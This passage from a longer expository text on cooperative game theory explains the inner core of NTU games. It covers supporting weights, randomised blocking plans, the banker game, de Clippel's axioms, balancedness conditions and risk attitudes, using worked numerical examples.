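But y is in V(S), so its weighted sum can't exceed v_λ(S), the largest weighted sum in V(S). Therefore no such y exists. The same argument rules out an alternative that gives one member more and the others the same, since no weight is zero.

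The converse fails in an example from *An Axiomatization of the Inner Core Using Appropriate Reduced Games* (de Clippel, 2005). Three parties can together reach any non-negative payoffs whose squares add up to 300 or less. Parties 1 and 2 alone can reach u₁² + 10u₂² ≤ 910, and the other groups can secure very little. The outcome (10, 10, 10) is in the core because parties 1 and 2 cannot get 10 each on their own, which would require 1,100 instead of 910. Only equal weights support this outcome, and at equal weights the pair's option (30, 1) is worth 31, while they now get 20. If party 1 could transfer 14 units to party 2 one for one, they would have 16 and 15. They cannot make that transfer, so anyone who calls (10, 10, 10) unstable needs to explain what the imaginary transfer stands for.

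### Finding the weights that support an outcome

To test a proposed outcome, one first finds the weights that support it in V(N), then compares the two sides of the inequality for each smaller coalition. If the frontier is smooth and has the equation g(x) = c, the weights are proportional to ∂g/∂xᵢ. On a ball, they are proportional to the payoffs. The λ-transfer value (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) in the first ball example therefore has supporting weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), at which parties 1 and 2 receive a weighted total of 8/9. Those two parties could reach only 2/3 on their own, and every other smaller coalition could reach only 0, so the fair outcome is stable.

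At a corner, many lists of weights support the same outcome, and if one list fails another may still pass. A second example of de Clippel's, adapted from joint work with Enrico Minelli, shows what can go wrong even when every list is available. The three parties can reach (3, 3, 3) and nothing that gives anyone more. Each pair has one lopsided option, worth 9 to one member and 0 to the other:

| Pair | Who gets 9 | Who gets 0 | Inequality | What it requires |
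|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Party 1 | Party 2 | 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ ≥ 9λ₁ | λ₂ ≥ 2λ₁ |
| 2 and 3 | Party 2 | Party 3 | 3λ₂ + 3λ₃ ≥ 9λ₂ | λ₃ ≥ 2λ₂ |
| 1 and 3 | Party 3 | Party 1 | 3λ₁ + 3λ₃ ≥ 9λ₃ | λ₁ ≥ 2λ₃ |

No pair can give both its members 3, so (3, 3, 3) is in the core. Some weights meet any two of the three requirements, but meeting all three would make λ₁ at least eight times itself. This is impossible for a positive weight, so the outcome is not in the inner core.

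A computer can run this search in general. For a fixed x, the condition for a coalition S and an option u in V(S) is

Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ 0,

which is linear in the weights. If each V(S) has finitely many corners, only the corners matter, because a weighted sum is always largest at one of them. One then scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses linear programming to make the smallest weight as large as possible. The outcome passes if that smallest weight comes out above zero. If the feasible sets are curved, the list of inequalities is infinite, but one can build it up as needed: find weights that satisfy the inequalities so far, compute v_λ(S) for each coalition, add the option that breaks the worst-violated inequality, and solve again.

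Sampling helps less here than it did with the Shapley value. One violated inequality in a random sample of coalitions is enough to show that particular weights fail, but finding none doesn't show that they pass, because an unsampled coalition might still leave. With 30 parties, showing that the weights pass therefore requires some structure in the problem, such as interchangeable parties.

### Weights as prices

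The inner core came out of work on markets. In 1969, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik showed which TU games describe what groups of traders can achieve in some market. In 1975, they showed that every payoff list in the core of such a game is competitive, meaning that traders end up with it when prices balance supply and demand. They conjectured that the same is true of the inner core when utility is not transferable, and Qin proved this in a 1993 paper on market games.

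Brangewitz and Gamp (2011), in *Competitive Outcomes and the Inner Core of NTU Market Games*, report the proof and describe the market it uses, which Louis Billera and Robert Bixby had constructed in the 1970s. Each party owns one unit of a personal input, which one can think of as its time, and wants only its own personal output. If every member of S puts in a unit of time, production can yield any combination of utilities in V(S). Let λᵢ be the price of party i's output and qᵢ the price of its time. Party i sells its time for qᵢ and can buy xᵢ = qᵢ/λᵢ units of output. In a competitive equilibrium no production plan makes a profit, so the output of a group is never worth more than the time it uses:

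v_λ(S) ≤ Σ qᵢ = Σ λᵢxᵢ.

These are the inequalities of the inner core. Aumann's comparison of weights to market prices is therefore exact in this setting, with λᵢ as the price of a unit of party i's utility. Qin also offered a looser analogy, quoted by Brangewitz and Gamp, in which each party is a country with its own currency and the ratios of the weights are exchange rates. This analogy explains why no weight can be zero. If a party's currency were worthless, the party could print any amount of it without using anyone's resources, so it would reject every finite payoff.

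Markets with different competitive prices can represent the same game. Brangewitz and Gamp report that, for any point in the inner core of a market game, Qin also constructed a market that represents the game and has that point as its only competitive payoff. They extend this result to a large class of closed subsets of the inner core. Someone who knows only V(S), what each coalition can achieve, therefore can't tell which prices would emerge.

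How much the test excludes depends on what smaller groups can gain. Brangewitz and Gamp (2011), in *Inner Core, Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions and Competitive Payoffs*, consider the case where no group smaller than N can gain anything and all the outcomes under negotiation are strictly positive. The inner core then consists of every outcome that maximises a product x₁^θ₁ × … × xₙ^θₙ for some positive bargaining powers θ. These powers are proportional to the weighted payoffs λᵢxᵢ, so one can calculate them for any efficient outcome under negotiation. The test therefore places no limit here on how unequal the shares can be. Shapley's fairness condition selects among these outcomes by making all the θᵢ equal.

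### A mediator who draws lots

Prices can explain the imaginary transfers if there is a market, but the other explanation needs only lotteries. Myerson announced a new interpretation of the inner core in *Fictitious-Transfers in Cooperative Game Theory* (1990). De Clippel credits a 1991 textbook by Myerson and Qin's *The Inner Core and the Strictly Inhibitive Set* (1993) with the result that the inner core contains the outcomes no "random blocking plan" can upset. Qin had the idea in a 1990 discussion paper, which Myerson cites, on what was then called the "strongly inhibitive set".

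Suppose that everyone is about to accept x. A mediator draws a coalition S with probability p(S) and invites its members to leave and take the payoffs w(S), which must lie in V(S). The plan goes ahead if everyone invited accepts. Someone who receives an invitation doesn't learn which coalition the mediator drew, and so compares x with the average over all the coalitions that would include them. In Qin's definition, the plan strictly blocks x if

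Σ p(S)wᵢ(S) / Σ p(S) ≥ xᵢ

for every party i, with both sums over the coalitions that contain i, and if the inequality is strict for at least one party. The strictly inhibitive set consists of the outcomes in V(N) that no such plan blocks. An ordinary breakaway is the special case in which one coalition has probability 1.

For the outcome (10, 10, 10), de Clippel's numbers yield a plan in which the mediator draws parties 1 and 2 with probability 1/11, and they take (30, 1). Otherwise the mediator draws all three, who take (√79, 11, 10), where √79 is about 8.9. Party 1 averages 10.8, party 2 averages 10.1, and party 3 gets 10 whenever it is drawn. The lottery substitutes for the missing payment, because party 1 gains 20 in the rare draw and gives up a little over one unit in each of the common ones.

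The outcome (3, 3, 3) needs a different plan. The mediator picks one of the three pairs, each with probability 1/3, and gives that pair its lopsided option. Each party belongs to two pairs and gets 9 in one and 0 in the other, so it averages 4.5 when one of its pairs is picked.

It takes only a line to show that no plan blocks an outcome in the inner core. Multiply each party's average gain by its weight and its chance of an invitation, and add up over the parties. A blocking plan would make the total positive. Grouped by coalition instead, the same total is

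Σ p(S) × [ Σ λᵢwᵢ(S) − Σ λᵢxᵢ ],

and every bracket is zero or negative by the inner core's inequalities.

Conversely, if no strictly positive weights satisfy all the linear inequalities from the computer test, those inequalities yield the blocking plan. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, they can then be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added so that no party's weight has a positive coefficient in the total and at least one has a negative coefficient. Scaled to add up to 1, the multipliers are the probabilities p(S), and the size of a negative coefficient is that party's average gain times its chance of an invitation. For (3, 3, 3), adding the three inequalities with equal multipliers gives 6(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) ≥ 9(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), and the corresponding lottery puts probability 1/3 on each pair.

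Farkas's lemma requires a finite list of inequalities, which is why Qin gets equality between the inner core and the strictly inhibitive set for polyhedral games, in which every feasible set has flat sides and finitely many corners. When the feasible sets are curved, the strictly inhibitive set still contains the inner core but can be larger. An outcome belongs to both sets or neither if the feasible sets are convex and all the weights that support the outcome in V(N) are strictly positive.

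The modified ball example, in which parties 1 and 2 can reach everything without party 3 that they could reach with it, shows the difference. No plan blocks (0.707, 0.707, 0), because giving party 3 anything would lower the average total of the other two below 1.414, the most they can have. Yet the only weights that support this outcome give party 3 zero, so it is outside the inner core. *Two remarks on the inner core* (de Clippel and Minelli, 2002) characterises Myerson's own definition with lexicographic weights, which rank outcomes by a first list and use later lists only to break ties. In the ball example, the first list could be (1, 1, 0) and the second (0, 0, 1). This is a borderline case in practice, but a decision-maker who needs a positive weight for every party would have to take it into account.

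### The banker game

A game that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972 shows how strong randomised blocking can be. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, traces a later example of de Clippel's back to it. Parties 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, and the money arrives in party 1's hands. Party 1 can send some to party 2, but three quarters of whatever it sends gets lost on the way. Party 3 is a banker who can move money without loss. So:

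- V({1, 2}) contains the payoffs with x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ 1, because each unit that reaches party 2 costs party 1 four units, and nothing flows the other way.
- V(N) contains all payoffs with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, including those in which a party pays in from its own pocket.
- Every other group gets 0.

An outcome is in the core if nobody gets less than 0, the payoffs add up to 1, and parties 1 and 2 can't both do better without the banker. The last condition requires x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ = 1 − x₂ − x₃, this is the same as x₃ ≤ 3x₂. The banker's fee, x₃, can therefore be up to three times what party 2 receives, and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is well within that limit.

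The frontier of V(N) is flat, so only equal weights support an outcome on it. At equal weights, parties 1 and 2 can reach a sum of 1 by leaving everything with party 1, so the inner core requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Nothing remains for the banker. The λ-game gives {1, 2} and N a worth of 1 and every other group 0, so the λ-transfer value is (1/2, 1/2, 0):

| | Outcomes | Most the banker can get |
|---|---|---|
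| Core | Non-negative, adding up to 1, with x₃ ≤ 3x₂ | 3/4 |
| Inner core | x₁ + x₂ = 1 with neither negative, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| λ-transfer value | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0 |

The outcome (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives the banker nothing, even though it depends on the banker's service. If party 1 sent half the money without the banker, party 2 would receive only 1/8. The λ-game doesn't reflect this loss because, at equal weights, it makes no difference who holds the money, and the pair reaches its highest total when party 1 keeps all of it. Other values for NTU games do pay the banker.

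In the plan that blocks (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), the mediator draws parties 1 and 2 with probability 0.45, and they take (1, 0). With probability 0.55 the mediator draws all three, who take (0, 0.76, 0.24).

| | Average when invited | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Party 2 | 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.76 = 0.418 | 0.40 |
| Banker | 0.24 | 0.20 |

When party 1 wins the draw it keeps the money, so nobody needs a bank. Parties 1 and 2 hire the banker only when party 2 wins. The same trick defeats any core outcome in which party 1 and the banker both get something. Let party 1 win with a probability just above x₁ and pay the banker just above x₃ when it is hired. Party 2 then averages close to

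(1 − x₁)(1 − x₃) = x₂ + x₁x₃,

which is more than x₂ by the product of the other two payoffs.

The banker accepts 0.24 when invited, but is invited only 55 per cent of the time, so the banker's average over all draws is 0.132, below the 0.20 on offer. Qin's definition counts only the average when invited, so the banker's loss in the other draws does not stop the plan. Whether that is reasonable depends on the setting. Qin also characterises the strictly inhibitive set through a dynamic matching process, in which one can picture many parties of each type. With 100 people in party 1's position and 100 in party 2's, 45 pairs would do without a banker and 55 would hire one. If there were also 100 bankers, 45 would be idle and ready to work for less, and competition would push the fee towards zero. If there is only one banker and no substitute, the zero fee is much harder to defend.

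This result also depends on whether V(N) lets a party pay the others so much that it ends with less than 0. If it doesn't, (0, 3/4, 1/4) joins the inner core with weights (1/4, 1, 1). Party 1's weight can be low because party 1 receives 0 and has no utility left to transfer to the others. The low weight reduces the weighted worth of {1, 2} to 1/4, which is less than party 2's payoff of 3/4. The banker can then earn a fee, but only in outcomes that leave party 1 with nothing.

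### Buying the others' cooperation

The inner core also follows from axioms. De Clippel has given three sets of them, and the first, in *An axiomatization of the inner core* (2003), follows the form of Aumann's axioms for the λ-transfer value. One of its axioms distinguishes the two solutions. It requires an acceptable outcome to remain acceptable when some groups lose options, as long as the outcome itself stays feasible. The λ-transfer value violates this. In the first ball example, removing the unused option of parties 1 and 2 moved the value from (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) to equal payoffs. The old outcome stays in the inner core, because removing an option can only make the inequalities easier to satisfy.

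The second set of axioms, from *Invariance with respect to Re-Evaluations of Coalitional Power* (de Clippel, 2003), starts from the idea that a group considering whether to leave could hire outsiders at the going rate. If the parties are about to agree on x, any group can add outsider i by paying them xᵢ. The axiom requires x to remain acceptable after recomputing what every group can do when it can hire this way. Combined with the requirement that nobody gets less than they could get alone, it leads to the core. If groups may also use lotteries to decide whom to hire, and the feasible sets are convex and smooth, it leads to the inner core, which is the largest solution that meets both requirements.

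The Shapley value fails this axiom even with transferable utility. In de Clippel's example, party 1 can earn 6 with the help of either party 2 or party 3, and no group without party 1 earns anything. The Shapley value is (4, 1, 1). At those rates party 1 could hire party 2 for 1 and keep 5, so it has a reason to reopen the division. The core gives party 1 all 6, because parties 2 and 3 can replace each other. Party 3 gets a share under the Shapley value because it would contribute in some orders of arrival, though a hiring market would pay it nothing for those contributions.

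De Clippel's 2005 paper turns the hiring idea into a consistency condition. Suppose the parties agree on payoffs x, some leave with their agreed payoffs, and the rest reconsider. In the smaller game that remains, each group may hire any of the absent parties at their agreed payoffs, and may draw lots to decide which. A solution is consistent if it still recommends the same payoffs to those who reconsider. In the banker game at (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), parties 1 and 2 could take (1, 0) without the banker, or hire the banker for 0.2 and take (0, 0.8). If they choose the first option with probability 0.45, they average (0.45, 0.44), so both do better than the agreed 0.4.

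On games that are convex, smooth and free of level stretches, de Clippel proves that the inner core is the only solution that satisfies three axioms:

- A party on its own takes the best it can get.
- The solution is consistent in the sense above.
- If x passes in every smaller game that arises in this way, it also passes in the full game.

The ordinary core satisfies the first and third axioms but violates the second once groups may use lotteries. The restriction to smooth games also matters, because the corner outcome (3, 3, 3) is acceptable in every smaller game but is outside the inner core of the full game. No lottery between a single pair and the grand coalition beats this outcome, and the blocking plan has to rotate through all three pairs.

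These axioms give someone who doubts the mediator little independent reason to accept the inner core, because the decisive step, hiring outsiders by lot at their agreed payoffs, is very close to a randomised blocking plan. They do make the doubt more precise, since anyone who rejects the inner core in favour of the larger core has to explain why groups that can use lotteries to choose among outcomes cannot use them to choose their partners.

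### What has to hold for the threat to be real

Randomised blocking requires enforceable contracts. In the banker game, party 2 gets nothing if the mediator draws the pair, and party 1 gets nothing if the mediator draws all three. Once the draw is public, the party left with nothing has no reason to go through with the plan, since refusing yields at least 0. The mediator must therefore collect binding acceptances before revealing the draw. Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, also uses a randomising mediator when the parties have private information. The mediator must then also give them reasons to report that information truthfully.

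The inner core also assumes that outsiders stay passive. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) surveys models in which coalitions form through explicit moves and countermoves. In the core, a group that can do better leaves without regard for those left behind, who may have good reason to stop it. Platt concludes that a procedure that yields exactly the core outcomes must either restrict what non-members can do or ensure that the departure doesn't harm them. The banker is a potential spoiler of this kind, but the inner core doesn't let it commit in advance to refusing any plan that sometimes leaves it out. If the banker could announce and keep such a commitment, it would remove the 0.55 branch, and the pair's own options could not then give both of them 0.4.

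A related assumption is that V(S) doesn't depend on how the players outside S organise themselves. Two firms that leave a research consortium may be able to sell a product on their own, but how much they earn depends on whether the remaining firms stay together and compete with them. Defining a single feasible set for the pair requires a guess about what the remaining firms will do, and the inner core result is only as reliable as that guess.

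Stability in the inner core differs from coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987 for parties who can talk but can't sign binding contracts. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own action while the others keep theirs fixed. A coalition-proof equilibrium must also withstand joint changes by groups, but only credible ones. A joint change is credible only if no smaller group within the group making it would gain by a further credible change.

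In Choi's counter-terrorism game, the inner core and coalition-proof equilibrium select different outcomes. If the United States and the European Union both attack, each gets 2. With equal weights, this outcome is in the inner core, since their total of 4 is the largest available and each can guarantee itself only −2. But each side gets 4 more by hardening its own targets than by attacking, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable treaty both harden and get −2 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. It is also coalition-proof, because the only joint change that would help both sides is a switch to attacking, and each would then go back to hardening. It is not in the core, because both sides would do better under a binding agreement to attack.

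*The Inner-Core of an N-Person Game* (Qin, 1994) gives sufficient conditions for a game to have at least one outcome that passes the inner core's test.

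## When stable weights exist and how far they are pinned down

Under mild conditions, some weights pass Shapley's fairness test, at least if zero weights are allowed. The inner core's test may have no solution, and when it has one, it often has far too many. If the smaller groups could earn a lot on their own, no outcome satisfies them all, and if they could earn very little, almost any outcome does.

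### Part-time coalitions

For games with side payments, there is an exact condition for a non-empty core. Imagine that each party has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and that a coalition working half the time earns half its worth. A schedule gives each coalition S a share of time γ_S, so that for every party the shares of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The game is balanced if no schedule earns more than the grand coalition does by working full time:

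Σ γ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every schedule.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley each proved that a TU game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. A non-empty core implies balance because, if x is in the core, each v(S) is at most what x gives the members of S, so the total value of a schedule is at most the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is v(N). Bondareva derived the theorem from linear programming duality, as Bludov and Musin (2025) recount in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*.

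In the voting example with side payments, the schedule in which each pair works half the time earns ½ × (20 + 15 + 15) = 25. The grand coalition earns only 20, so the core is empty. If the pairs could alternate, they could pay the parties (10, 10, 5), and no coalition could do better for all its members. Bludov and Musin call the set of stable payoffs that such schedules can support the fractional core, and every NTU game has at least one such payoff. Alternating is little help with a single joint decision, which applies to everyone all the time. They also show that the fractional core can be empty once coalitions can threaten one another.

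Balancedness has two versions for games without side payments. In Herbert Scarf's 1967 version, if every coalition in a schedule could give its own members their payoffs from a list x, then the grand coalition must be able to deliver x as well. Each party's payoff in x is the same for every coalition it works for. Scarf proved that balancedness in this sense guarantees a non-empty core.

Qin (1993), in *A Conjecture of Shapley and Shubik on Competitive Outcomes*, uses a stricter version, often called cardinal balancedness. It requires the grand coalition to be able to match every list of the parties' average payoffs over the schedule, even when a party gets a lot from one coalition and nothing from another. If V(N) is convex, this amounts to requiring that the λ-game be balanced, and so have a nonempty core, for every list of weights.

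Some shared decisions meet even the stricter condition, cardinal balancedness. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, study parties who pool resources to pay for public goods such as bus lines, with utilities that are linear in the amount of each good. If nobody dislikes any of the goods, the game is balanced in Scarf's sense. The proof weights each design in a schedule by its share of time and adds them up into one design that the grand coalition can afford. This design gives each party its average utility over the schedule, plus whatever it gains from goods that other coalitions would have built. Each party therefore gets at least its average, which also establishes cardinal balancedness.

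The core can be empty when a party dislikes a good. In one of their examples, each of three parties has a budget of 1. Each unit spent on good A gives parties 1 and 2 a gain of 2/3 each and party 3 a loss of 2/3, while each unit spent on good B gives all three parties a gain of 1/3 each. Without party 3, the other two would spend 2 on A and get 4/3 each, so the grand coalition must spend at least 1 on A to match that. But party 3 alone could get 1/3 from B, and the grand coalition can match that only by spending at most 2/3 on A.

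Even when a core exists, it may be hard to check whether a given outcome is in it. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that this problem is co-NP-complete for balanced games of this kind, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

### Three pairs and no stable weights

A game can have a large core and an empty inner core. Suppose three parties can divide 1 between them in any way. Each pair can also earn 1 without the third party, but the money arrives in one member's hands and, as between parties 1 and 2 in the banker game, three quarters of whatever that member passes on gets lost:

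- V({1, 2}) contains the payoffs with x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1.
- V({2, 3}) contains the payoffs with x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 1.
- V({3, 1}) contains the payoffs with x₃ + 4x₁ ≤ 1.

Nobody in a pair can get more than 1, and a party alone gets 0.

Equal thirds are in the core, because a pair would need 5/3 to give both its members 1/3. The core is a triangle with corners at (1/13, 3/13, 9/13) and its two rotations, so a party's share can be anything from 1/13 to 9/13. Scarf's condition holds with slack for the schedule that uses all three pairs, because adding the three inequalities gives 5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3, so payoffs that are feasible for every pair total at most 3/5.

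None of these outcomes is in the inner core. The frontier of V(N) is flat, so only equal weights support an outcome on it. At equal weights, a pair's largest total is 1, reached when the member who receives the money keeps it all. The λ-game is therefore a majority game, in which any two or three parties are worth 1 and a single party is worth 0. If each of the three pairs formed half the time, their combined worth would be 3/2, which exceeds the 1 that all three parties can get together, so the λ-game is not balanced and its core is empty.

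A mediator can defeat equal thirds with a lottery that draws each pair with probability 1/3 and lets the member who receives the money keep it. Every party belongs to two pairs and gets 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so it averages 1/2 when approached. Other lotteries defeat other core outcomes.

The size of the transfer loss makes no difference here. If party 1 had to give up 1,000 units instead of four for each unit that reached party 2, the pairs could share almost nothing, but the λ-game would stay the same. Although this game has no stable weights, equal weights pass the fairness test, because the Shapley value then gives each party 1/3, which is feasible.

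### Keeping every weight above zero

Cardinal balancedness rules out games like this one, since it gives every λ-game a nonempty core. The remaining step is to find weights at which some division in the core of the λ-game is also feasible for the parties without transfers. The fixed-point argument for the λ-transfer value works here if we measure each party's gap from a core division instead of from its Shapley share. The core divisions at given weights form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem still applies. A party with zero weight is worth 0 alone in the λ-game, so a core division gives it at least 0 and its gap cannot be negative. As before, every gap must then be zero.

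This argument produces weights that satisfy all the inequalities, but some weights may be zero, and the inner core requires every weight to be positive. Qin notes that the inner core can be empty even when the game and all its smaller games are balanced.

A small example shows how. An owner has a room for a day, and two guests want it. The owner gets 1 from having the room occupied, whoever stays, and a guest gets 1 from having it all day. Nobody can pay anybody. All three together can give the owner 1 and let the guests share the day, so V(N) requires x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. This game is cardinally balanced. But the owner and the first guest can get 1 each, so their inequality is

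λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ ≥ λ₁ + λ₂.

If the weights are positive, this forces x₂ = 1, and the inequality for the owner and the second guest forces x₃ = 1. The day is not long enough for both, so at least one guest must have zero weight.

Now suppose the guests can transfer payoff to the owner, but each unit a guest gives up raises the owner's payoff by only a small amount ε. The guests compete until the owner has everything, and the only inner-core outcome is (1 + ε, 0, 0). If the owner's weight is 1, a guest's weight can be at most ε. As ε shrinks, these positive weights approach (1, 0, 0), which no longer qualifies because the guests' weights are zero. Positivity is the hard part of an existence proof because fixed-point theorems need a set of weights that includes its limits, and a limit of positive weights can be zero.

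Whether half a day each is unstable in the original example depends on the definition of blocking. Consider a lottery that gives one guest or the other the room for the whole day. It raises each guest's average, conditional on being invited, from 1/2 to 1 and leaves the owner's at 1. This lottery blocks the half-day split under Qin's definition, which requires only one strict gain. It doesn't under Myerson's version, which de Clippel and Minelli characterise with lexicographic weights, because everyone the mediator may approach has to gain and the owner can't get more than 1.

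Qin's 1994 conditions exclude such cases without excluding too much else. An easy sufficient condition is that the game is balanced with slack, meaning that the grand coalition can give everyone strictly more than any schedule of smaller coalitions can. Qin's conditions cover all these games and others besides. They work with a floor, 1/m, for weights that add up to 1:

1. If every weight is at or above the floor, the λ-game must pass the usual balancedness test.
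2. If some weights are below the floor, raise them to the floor, but let those parties work for only part of their time. A party at half the floor works half the time. At the raised weights, no schedule may earn more than the *original* weighted sum of some outcome that is best at the raised weights.

The owner and guests fail the second condition, for example when the floor is 0.1 and the weights are 0.9 for the owner and 0.05 for each guest. Raising the guests' weights to 0.1 leaves each guest with half its time, and the owner can spend half the day with each of them. Either pair is worth 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the schedule earns 1. The best outcomes for all three give the owner 1 and the guests 1 between them, which is worth 0.95 at the original weights. Lowering the floor narrows the difference but never removes it.

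Another theorem replaces slack with a condition on the frontier that is usually easier to check. If the game is cardinally balanced and V(N) is convex, the inner core is non-empty whenever only positive weights support the efficient outcomes that give every party at least what it could get alone. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that each outcome the grand coalition can't improve for everyone at once has some supporting weights above a common positive floor.

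De Clippel guarantees positive weights by assuming that a party who gets at least its stand-alone payoff can always give up something to make all the others better off. He calls this a very weak form of transferable utility. The owner can't make both guests better off this way, because leaving the room empty helps neither of them.

Many exchange economies meet these conditions, and their market prices provide the weights. Suppose each party has a concave utility function, always wants more of every good and owns something to start with. At competitive prices, let μᵢ be the utility party i would gain per unit of extra income, and set λᵢ = 1/μᵢ. Because utility is concave, a party's weighted gain from any other bundle is at most the extra amount the bundle costs. A group that redistributes only its own goods has no extra money to spend, so it cannot raise its weighted sum of utilities. The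 competitive outcome is therefore in the inner core. For smooth economies of this kind, de Clippel and Minelli also prove that the inner core contains every allocation that no coalition can improve on with random plans.

Iehlé (2004), in *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*, relaxes the definition instead. An outcome is in the *weak* inner core if it is in the ordinary core and the grand coalition cannot raise its weighted sum at some set of weights, some of which may be zero. Those weights must also be an average of exchange rates that are admissible within the coalitions that can only just reach the outcome. Smaller coalitions no longer have to pass the weighted test. In the three-pair example, equal thirds qualify with equal weights even though a lottery over the pairs still defeats them, so the weak inner core does not guarantee stability against lotteries.

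Iehlé's existence result comes from a theorem in Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2004), *Payoffs-dependent Balancedness and Cores*. The theorem lets the exchange rates in the balancedness test vary with the payoffs. Arkadi Predtetchinski and Jean-Jacques Herings independently proved that this version of balancedness is necessary as well as sufficient for a non-empty core. *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (2026) notes that the theorem can also be used to select among core outcomes, since it guarantees one that meets an additional requirement on the exchange rates.

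### When almost anything is stable

In pure bargaining, where no group smaller than N can gain anything, existence is easy and choice is the problem. By the result of Brangewitz and Gamp, every list of positive bargaining powers θ then gives a stable outcome, known as an asymmetric Nash solution. Taking logarithms turns the product that it maximises into Σ θᵢ log xᵢ, whose slope in xᵢ is θᵢ/xᵢ. At the maximum these slopes support the outcome, so the weights are

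λᵢ = θᵢ/xᵢ, up to a common multiple.

How much freedom this leaves in the weights depends on the frontier. For three parties and outcomes that give everyone something:

| What the three can reach together | Outcomes that pass | Weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 | Every full division | Equal weights only |
| x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1 | Every efficient outcome | Any positive weights, each list with its own outcome |
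| Each payoff at most 1 | (1, 1, 1) only | Any positive weights |

A flat frontier determines the weights, but they don't help choose among the outcomes on it. At a corner, the outcome is determined even though many different weights support it. If some available outcomes give a party nothing, the inner core can be larger than the set of asymmetric Nash solutions, because no positive θ selects such an outcome.

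Markets do not determine θ either. Brangewitz and Gamp show that every bargaining game is a market game, meaning some market gives each group S of traders exactly the options in V(S). Qin's construction therefore applies, so for every θ, some market of this kind has the corresponding Nash solution as its only competitive payoff.

Threats from smaller groups reduce the freedom. In the three-pair example, suppose each pair can earn c instead of 1, with the same losses in transfer. Only equal weights are possible, and the inner core then requires every pair to receive at least c, so no party can get more than 1 − c:

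| What a pair can earn | What each party can get in the inner core |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 exactly |
| More than 2/3 | No stable outcome |

Here stability singles out one outcome only at the threshold beyond which no stable outcome exists. This is partly due to the symmetry, since the example of the owner and guests with costly payments has a single stable outcome for every positive ε. In that example the two guests can replace each other, and competition between them leaves only one stable outcome.

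A threat available to only one side can limit the weights in only one direction. In the first ball example, parties 1 and 2 could secure x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 without party 3. An outcome on the ball passes the inner-core test if x₁² + x₂² is at least as large as the larger of x₁ and x₂, which limits x₃ to at most 0.707. Party 3 has no positive minimum because no group that includes it can make a threat. If parties 1 and 2 have equal weights, party 3's weight can be anywhere from just above zero to 1.41 times theirs. The λ-transfer value puts it at half of theirs.

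### When the two rules agree

A λ-transfer value is in the inner core whenever its weights are positive and its λ-game is convex. A game is convex, in a different sense from a feasible set, if a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Kern's cardinal-convex games have this property at every list of weights. Suppose the parties arrive in some order, and let S be any group. When a member of S arrives, the members of S who came earlier are already there, possibly with others, so the new arrival adds at least what it would have added to those earlier members alone. The members of S therefore collect at least v_λ(S) between them. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders.

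The fair outcome is stable if the λ-game is convex at the solution's weights, which are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) in the first ball example. Party 1 adds 2/3 when it joins party 2 alone and 1 when it joins parties 2 and 3 together. Party 3 adds nothing when it joins either of the others alone and 1/3 when it joins both. The λ-game is convex, so the fair outcome had to be stable.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the two rules to agree. When each of the three pairs can earn c, a party adds c by joining one other party and 1 − c by joining two, so the λ-game is convex only if c is at most 1/2. Equal thirds remain in the inner core until c reaches 2/3. Even when the rules agree, stability alone may not determine the fair outcome. At c = 0.5, stability allows any party to get anywhere from nothing to half, and the fairness condition is needed to select equal thirds.

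### Attitudes to risk

Because the inner core depends on lotteries, it also depends on how the parties feel about risk. Replacing a party's utility xᵢ by an increasing convex function fᵢ(xᵢ) makes the party less averse to risk, and Qin found that such changes shrink the inner core. Suppose an outcome x is in the inner core after the change, with weights μᵢ. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so any group that could raise its weighted sum in the old units, with weights λᵢ = μᵢfᵢ′(xᵢ), could raise its sum in the new units, with weights μᵢ, by at least as much. No group can raise its sum in the new units, so x was also in the inner core before the change. An outcome that was in the inner core before the change may not be in it afterwards.

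The three-pair example shows how much this can matter. Suppose its payoffs are amounts of money and each party's utility is the square root of the money it receives. Equal thirds then give each party a utility of 0.577, and equal weights support that outcome. Any pair has a total utility of 1.155 under equal thirds. If the pair acted alone, its best division would give 0.8 in money to the member who receives the payoff and 0.05 to the other, for a total utility of only 1.118. Equal thirds are therefore in the inner core. The parties also no longer prefer the lottery over pairs, because an even chance of getting 1 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than 0.577.

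Squaring these utilities is a convex transformation that restores the original game, whose inner core is empty. The money each group could earn is the same in both versions, so knowing those amounts exactly may not be enough to tell whether stable weights exist.

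## Harsanyi's value and the consistent value

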